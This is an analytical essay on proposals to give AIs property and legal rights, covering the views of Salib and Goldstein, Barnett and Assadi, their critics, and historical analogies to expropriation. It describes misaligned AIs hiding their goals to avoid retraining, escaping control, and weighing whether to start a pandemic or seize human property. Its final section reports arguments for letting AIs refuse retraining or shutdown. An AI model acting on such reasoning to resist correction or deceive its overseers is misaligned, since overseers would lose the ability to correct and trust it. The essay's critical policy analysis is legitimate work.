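An AI with property could buy computing power, weapons or political influence. Rights might then replace a war that humans could have won with one that they would certainly lose.

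Salib and Goldstein reply that rights make little difference for the least and most powerful AIs. Low-power AIs would remain easy to control, and if the first candidates for rights are high-power AIs, "We are dead either way." For moderate-power AIs, they consider war "practically assured" without rights, so rights can at worst delay it. The delay makes things worse only if an AI uses its rights to become so strong that it no longer either fears war or gains from trade.

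This reply relies heavily on the claim that war is almost certain without AI rights. To illustrate with invented odds, suppose humans would win half of all early wars and no late ones. If an early war is certain without rights, granting them improves humanity's chances as long as the risk of a late war is below 50%. If the risk of an early war is only 30%, the risk of a late one must be below 15%. People who doubt that the prisoner's dilemma describes the present situation therefore have reason to be more cautious about granting rights.

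Salib and Goldstein would pair these rights with duties meant to keep AIs from growing too strong. The law could forbid AIs from buying weapons or political influence and from improving themselves without human oversight, and it could require them to record how they use their computing power. An AI that expects to be deleted anyway has nothing to lose by breaking these rules, but the law could punish an AI that owns property by taking some of it. They would base each penalty on how much the offence helped the AI escape control, even if the offence had not yet caused harm.

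Duties of this kind work only if inspectors can detect violations, and they do not stop companies from building stronger AIs themselves. Salib and Goldstein therefore also want humans to keep the ability to make a war damaging for AIs. One possibility is a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs took over. Losing that production would hurt AIs much more than people, who can do most of their computing on ordinary chips.

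### When to grant the rights

Salib and Goldstein would grant rights before AIs reach moderate power, and ideally as soon as AIs can benefit from using them. Some AIs still bargain poorly; one customer talked a company's chatbot into an 80% discount on an £8,000 order. But they think waiting too long is more dangerous than acting too early. While AIs are weak, humans could still force them to work for nothing, so choosing to pay them would be a costly and therefore convincing sign of good intentions.

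Rights granted to AIs early might be hard to withdraw once AIs had become part of everyday economic life. Salib and Goldstein are not very worried about this, because they expect people would unite to override the rights if AIs did something frightening. But the easier it is for humans to override the rights, the less an AI can rely on them. A peaceful AI might fear losing everything because of what another AI had done, and by Salib and Goldstein's account that fear would be a reason to attack first.

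## Barnett and Assadi: would AIs that own property respect human property?

Barnett borrows much of Salib and Goldstein's plan but puts more weight on honesty, since an AI that can lawfully get what it wants has less reason to deceive anyone. Assadi drops the plan's reliance on trade and argues that AIs would leave human property alone even if people had nothing left to sell.

Both men work at Mechanize, a company that sells leading AI labs simulated tasks for training their models. Barnett accepts that he stands to profit from his views, but says he formed the main ones before he could profit from them.

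### A lawful path for misaligned AIs

In *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), Barnett predicts that AIs able to plan far ahead and act alone will appear within about a decade, and that some will be misaligned. He expects the first of them to be too weak to take over the world. Like Salib and Goldstein, he thinks they would want to escape their owners' control. They might copy themselves to computers their owners do not control, or ask for legal rights.

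Researchers on "AI control", such as Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, want safeguards that hold even if an AI tries to evade them. Barnett would keep some of these, but he thinks control alone leads to an arms race. A misaligned AI that reveals its goals risks deletion or retraining, so it has reason to hide them. If it could own property and make contracts, it could pursue its goals openly. And if AIs turn out to be aligned, Barnett thinks people would lose little by granting these rights, because aligned AIs could give their income to people.

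Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, compared this to stopping burglary by handing burglars the money. Wherever the law sets its limits, he argued, a capable AI that wants something outside them will look for sneaky ways to get it. For example, an AI that is allowed to own property but not to release a pandemic will still consider releasing one if that would help it get what it wants.

Barnett answered with the example of an AI that wants only paperclips. If it had roughly human abilities, it would risk imprisonment or deactivation if it stole, and either would stop it from getting paperclips. It would do better to earn money and buy them. He cited the political scientist James Fearon, who argued in 1995 that rational parties go to war because bargaining fails, not simply because they want different things.

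Byrnes was not persuaded. He thought people rarely look for ways to cheat because nearly all of them badly want to fit in, and that AIs might not share this desire. He imagined an AI that could double its wealth if its human business partners died in a pandemic, with a 40% chance of getting caught if it started one. If it would lose everything when caught, a 60% chance of doubling its wealth is worth 1.2 times what it has now, so an AI that cared only about its average return would start the pandemic. It would hold back if the chance of getting caught were above 50%.

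This example shows that property rights are of little use without good policing. It does not show that they make AIs more dangerous, since an AI that owns nothing has even less to lose. Barnett's reply to Byrnes works for AIs that the police can usually catch, and he limited the paperclip example to an AI of about human ability.

### Barnett's moral case

In January 2025 Barnett argued that preventing human disempowerment should not override every other aim. He distinguished violent disempowerment from a peaceful kind, in which humans lose most of their share of wealth and influence but AIs do not attack or rob them. People let children grow up, gain adult freedoms and sometimes become powerful. Barnett sees no good reason to refuse the same to an equally sophisticated mind just because it runs on a computer.

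Barnett accepts that people have long experience of how children turn out and almost none with AIs, and that this justifies caution. AIs could also be created in far greater numbers, and far faster, than families can raise children. Barnett defines the peaceful outcome as one in which AIs do not take humans' wealth, but this leaves open the main question of why AIs that held most of the power would not take it.

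A month later, in *AI welfare vs. AI rights* (2025), Barnett argued that advocates for AIs had focused too much on protecting them from harm. For a typical adult, he wrote, perhaps the most important rights are economic ones, such as the rights to choose a job, earn income and own property. He expects the same to be true of AIs that can plan, negotiate and use the courts. One reader replied that this moves attention from the most vulnerable digital minds to the most powerful, and that a right not to be tortured matters far more than a right to start a business. Barnett answered that sophisticated AIs may be very numerous, and that economic rights can prevent abuse, since an AI that owned its hardware or chose who ran it could escape a cruel operator. This helps only AIs capable of using such rights, so it does not fully answer the reader.

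Barnett argued that humans treat animals as they do largely because animals cannot negotiate or make agreements, and he expected AIs and humans to do better because they can talk to each other. A reader replied that American slaveholders could talk to the people they enslaved, while most societies protect infants, who cannot speak. Being able to communicate therefore does not guarantee decent treatment, and is not always necessary for it. Barnett also credits institutions and incentives. This is more plausible, but they would have to keep working after humans had lost most of their influence over them.

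His more recent writing does not try to show that humans would keep that influence. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), he justifies faster progress largely by the better medicine and greater prosperity it would bring to people alive today. In *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, he compares humans facing replacement to hunter-gatherers facing agriculture, who might also have felt that their world was ending. Barnett also expects AIs and humans to coexist peacefully, and considers the risk of human extinction small but credible. He thinks preventing an AI takeover might only delay the end of human control.

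### Assadi's argument from precedent

Barnett's peaceful outcome depends on AIs having a reason to respect human property, and Assadi gives one in *The case for AI property rights*. He argues that AIs with property would not seize human property because doing so would endanger their own. Each AI would fear that its property would be taken next. Even an AI that nobody threatened would have less to buy, because others would stop working and investing.

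Assadi's main example is Alaska, where property not owned by the federal government is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. Assadi accepts that other Americans care about Alaskans, but he thinks they refrain mainly because this would destroy trust in property everywhere.

As evidence of the damage, he cites War Communism, the policy under which the Bolsheviks nationalised industry and requisitioned crops between 1918 and 1921. He told AXRP that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia was fighting a civil war at the time, so expropriation does not explain the whole collapse. The Bolsheviks also took farms and factories from the people who ran them, whereas Assadi's argument concerns owners who no longer work.

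A simple calculation, which is not Assadi's, shows when the fear of damage would be enough. Suppose AIs own a share *a* of all wealth and humans own the rest, 1 − *a*. If AIs seize everything and the loss of trust destroys a fraction *L* of all wealth, they end up with 1 − *L*. As a group they gain if

1 − *L* > *a*, or equivalently *L* < 1 − *a*.

AIs therefore gain from seizing human property whenever the fraction of total wealth destroyed is smaller than the human share. Alaska's $1 trillion is less than 1% of American wealth, so taking it would be a mistake even if the damage were slight. Humans after AGI may instead own most wealth. If they still own 90%, AIs gain from seizure unless it destroys more than 90% of the total. The argument is strongest once the human share is small, and weakest if AIs become able to seize property while humans still own most of it. That could happen because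 military power could shift much faster than the human share shrinks, which might be slowly, as the earlier example of patient AI investors showed.

The AIs must also own something. If Hanson is right about subsistence wages, most AIs will have few savings to protect. They might still fear a general economic collapse, but the fear of losing property would mainly restrain rich AIs.

### Would AIs see themselves as next?

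AIs could take from humans without alarming one another if they had a clear rule for whom to rob. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, suggested that the rule could be based on usefulness. Alaskans work and could fight back, and other Americans can imagine being in their place. But humans who produced nothing would be in a different position from AIs that did all the work.

Assadi replied that AIs that are useful today will later become obsolete. He imagined weak "A" AIs, better "B" AIs and excellent "C" AIs. When the A AIs fall behind, they will stop working and live on their savings, just like humans. A rule that lets others take property from those who aren't useful is bad for anyone who expects to become useless. This answers Filan's objection if AI progress continues and old AIs cannot upgrade themselves. Assadi said that if AIs could keep upgrading, perhaps humans could too. Filan thought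 that engineers could design AIs to be easy to upgrade, whereas nobody designed the human brain that way.

The best AIs might never expect to become obsolete. Filan imagined that they did 60% of the work and weaker AIs did 40%. Assadi thought the weaker ones might strike or demand higher wages if they saw humans robbed. Filan pointed out that the strongest AIs could instead kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Assadi answered that computers are easier to destroy than land, so threatened AIs could leave nothing worth taking. Assadi also said that small, cheap models might always be the best choice for simple work. Neither reply is certain, and Filan called the question of how well owners could protect their computers "very open".

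Filan also raised the possibility of a chain reaction. Each AI might have only a 0.5% chance of taking some human property, but once one did, the others would have less reason to hold back. With 100 such AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one would do so is about 39%. Assadi found this "somewhat concerning" and suggested that AIs might police one another.

### Could AIs coordinate against humans alone?

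Assadi describes secure property as a focal point, an arrangement people settle on because each expects the others to. He considers three alternatives to the present arrangement: property rights only for a single superintelligence, only for minds with superhuman skill at coordination, or only for AIs.

Assadi accepts that his argument fails against a single AI that needs nobody else. He puts the chance of an explosion in AI software at 5–10%. Whether one happens depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If *r* is above 1, each improvement speeds up the next. Assadi thinks recent data make this about as likely as not, but those data come from years when computing power and training data were growing too, whereas the supply of chips would be almost fixed in a sudden explosion. He also expects AIs to join the economy gradually because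 their skills are so uneven. One of his examples, that the smartest AIs lacked robot hands, is already dated, because a robot running Google's models has since sorted parts in car factories.

The second possibility resembles Yudkowsky's fear that AIs could read each other's source code and agree to cut humans out. Assadi replies that neural networks are opaque even to themselves, so reading an AI's code would not prove that the AI meant to keep a promise. AIs could jointly build a "treaty bot" to enforce a deal, but one side might hide a back door in it. Even perfectly rational parties can fail to agree if they have private information or cannot commit to keeping a deal later. These are good reasons to doubt that AIs would coordinate perfectly, but they may not need to in order to take human property, since American settlers took land from Native Americans without perfect coordination.

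Humans do not extend property rights to ants, and Filan wondered whether AIs might have forms of cooperation as far beyond humans as trade is beyond ants. Assadi answered that a man selling ice cream on a beach does not understand Amazon's corporate structure, yet Amazon does not seize his cart. He thought people could take part at whatever level they understood, as long as they and the AIs began in the same property system. But the police protect the ice cream seller from Amazon, and Amazon does not control the police, which weakens the example.

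Filan then asked why people kill pigs if they should worry that AIs will one day treat humans the same way. Assadi said that most people have never thought about future AIs, while AIs will certainly know that later AIs are coming. He added that perhaps he should become a vegetarian again. Filan noted that most people who work on AI risk have thought about future AIs and still eat meat. This is weak evidence about AIs, but it suggests that fear of setting a precedent does not easily make people change convenient habits.

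On the third possibility, that only AIs would have property, Assadi argues that most natural divisions between groups do not lead to wars of extermination. He thinks that denying AIs rights would make the division between humans and AIs more dangerous, and he cites the massacre of French people in Haiti in 1804, after a successful slave revolt. *On owning galaxies*, which criticizes the idea that today's shares will buy a stake in the cosmos, grants that many AIs might respect property among themselves but sees no reason for them to include humans, who would not be parties to the agreement. Assadi answers that humans and AIs would already share one system, and that an AI would have to trust the others to stop after removing the humans.

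### Tasmania and the Cherokees

Tasmania is the hardest historical case for that answer. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia about 12,000 years ago, and by Assadi's account its people had lost many technologies by the time Europeans arrived around 1800. Settlers killed many of them and moved the few survivors to a penal colony, where most died. The settlers kept their own titles and contracts throughout, and still trusted property among themselves after dispossessing the Tasmanians.

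Assadi raised this case himself. He replied that the gap in technology between the Tasmanians and Europeans was enormous and that they had never shared a property system. When Filan suggested that AIs could eventually be at least as far ahead of humans, Assadi agreed, but expected humans and AIs to have shared a system for a long time by then. His reply therefore depends entirely on that shared system.

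The Cherokees are a harder test of that difference, because they had treaties with the United States, had taken up modern farming and had a government similar to the American one. Andrew Jackson's administration took their land anyway. Assadi calls this irrational, because it made other tribes less willing to trust American promises and worsened later wars. That may be true, but white Americans kept buying and selling land with confidence in their own titles. A shared legal framework helped the Cherokees less than Assadi's argument would predict, and AIs that took human property because they misjudged their own interests would be just as dangerous as AIs that had judged them correctly.

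### Taking part of it, legally

Most conquerors did not take everything. Some Indian royal houses kept lands until 1948, well after the British conquest, and the Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility. Assadi also tells of an adviser who persuaded the Mongols to tax the Chinese instead of killing them and turning their farms into pasture. But the Mongols had a reason to spare people whose work they could tax, and AIs would not have that reason to spare retired humans.

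Filan asked about partial expropriation, and Assadi agreed that it can be rational. Assadi described Thomas Jefferson's plan to pressure Native Americans into giving up most of their land in return for tools and training in farming, which would let them live on perhaps a tenth of it. He called the plan economically rational, though he did not say it was just. He expects wars and revolutions to continue after AGI and some people to lose property in them.

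Taxes could take much of people's wealth without frightening anyone. Over 50 years, a 2% annual wealth tax would leave an owner with about 36% of what they would otherwise have had. Governments often change tax laws, and investors keep investing. Assadi's own example of secure property is the Nordic countries, which are known for high taxes. *Dos Capital*, a commentary on plans to tax wealth after AGI, calls such taxes "the central 'nice' case of not respecting private property".

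The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel hopes that taxation will work in humans' favour. He compares AIs to American workers, who give up roughly 20% of a six-figure income to support old people because paying is easier than becoming an outlaw or emigrating. They might refuse if the rate were 99%. A reader replied that such transfers probably require humans to keep great political influence, which groups have rarely done after losing their economic power. If humans lost that influence, the same tax system could take from them instead. The precedent argument does little to rule this out, because a moderate tax on idle wealth would not make AIs afraid of losing everything.

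It also doesn't address bad bargains. *On owning galaxies* warns that a much smarter AI could get people to sign away their property in a legally binding way. Such a deal wouldn't make anyone's title less secure, because the owner would have agreed to it. A law could restrict these deals, but humans would have to know which ones to forbid.

In a comment on *On owning galaxies*, the blogger Scott Alexander argued that property might survive for a different reason. If AIs follow the rules their makers give them, including national law, the companies and officials in charge may keep the present economic order because they benefit from it. He did not think this would help if alignment failed: "If AI is misaligned, obviously nobody gets anything." Assadi's argument is meant to cover many cases of misalignment too, which makes it valuable if it works.

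### Would property rights lead companies to align AIs?

Assadi also claims that AI property rights would give companies a commercial reason to solve alignment. Training an AI is expensive. If the AI could keep its wages, its maker would recover the cost only if the AI wanted to pay. Companies would therefore try to build AIs that willingly shared their income, and would avoid building AIs they could not align.

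Filan objected that companies already have reason to prevent an AI revolt. Assadi answered that each company bears only part of that risk. He recalled that after Nat Turner's slave rebellion, someone in a debate in the Virginia legislature compared slavery to keeping a tiger farm, which may be profitable for the owner but endangers the neighbours. Wages would reward each company for its own success. This is a good reply, but wages would give a company reason to want its AI to send it money, not necessarily to want the AI to respect everybody else's property. A misaligned AI might also pay for years while it was weak.

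Having AIs hand all their wages to their makers is also in tension with the precedent argument, because an AI that accumulates nothing has little to lose if property collapses. Filan made the related point that if companies can align AIs this well, humans hardly need the protection of AI property rights. Assadi answered that alignment and property rights would protect humans at different times. He expects the first AIs to be easy to align but the values of later ones to drift, and he wants the property system in place before that happens. Like Salib, he was also open to a compromise in which a company keeps a share of its AI's earnings.

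He put the risk of something like human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5–10% if his proposal were adopted, and perhaps twice that if it were not. Most of the remaining risk comes from a single AI, or a tightly coordinated group, that quickly outgrows the rest of the economy.

### Rights and the power to correct AIs

If AIs' values do drift, people will want to retrain them, and rights could prevent this. An AI that owns itself can refuse retraining, and one that owns its hardware can be difficult to switch off. Barnett supports both kinds of ownership, though he would not grant every right an AI asks for. Assadi would give rights only to AIs with persistent desires across many situations, and he told AXRP that it did not make sense to give them to Claude 4.5 Opus, a leading model at the time. But a mistake in an AI's values would be most dangerous if the AI had such persistent desires.

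Governments may face this choice before anyone has settled the theory. Brakel (2026) reports in *Should AIs be people too?* that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, outlined the idea of "non-human corporations" in the Financial Times in June 2026.

Barnett's best reply is that the power to correct AIs is less useful than it seems if it makes them hide what needs correcting. An AI that could admit to strange goals without losing them would have less reason to lie. But people who learned of the problem this way would have given up one of the main ways to fix it. They could instead keep the power to correct AIs and try paying them to be honest, but an AI that expected to be retrained would have little use for the money, since its later self might spend it on different goals.
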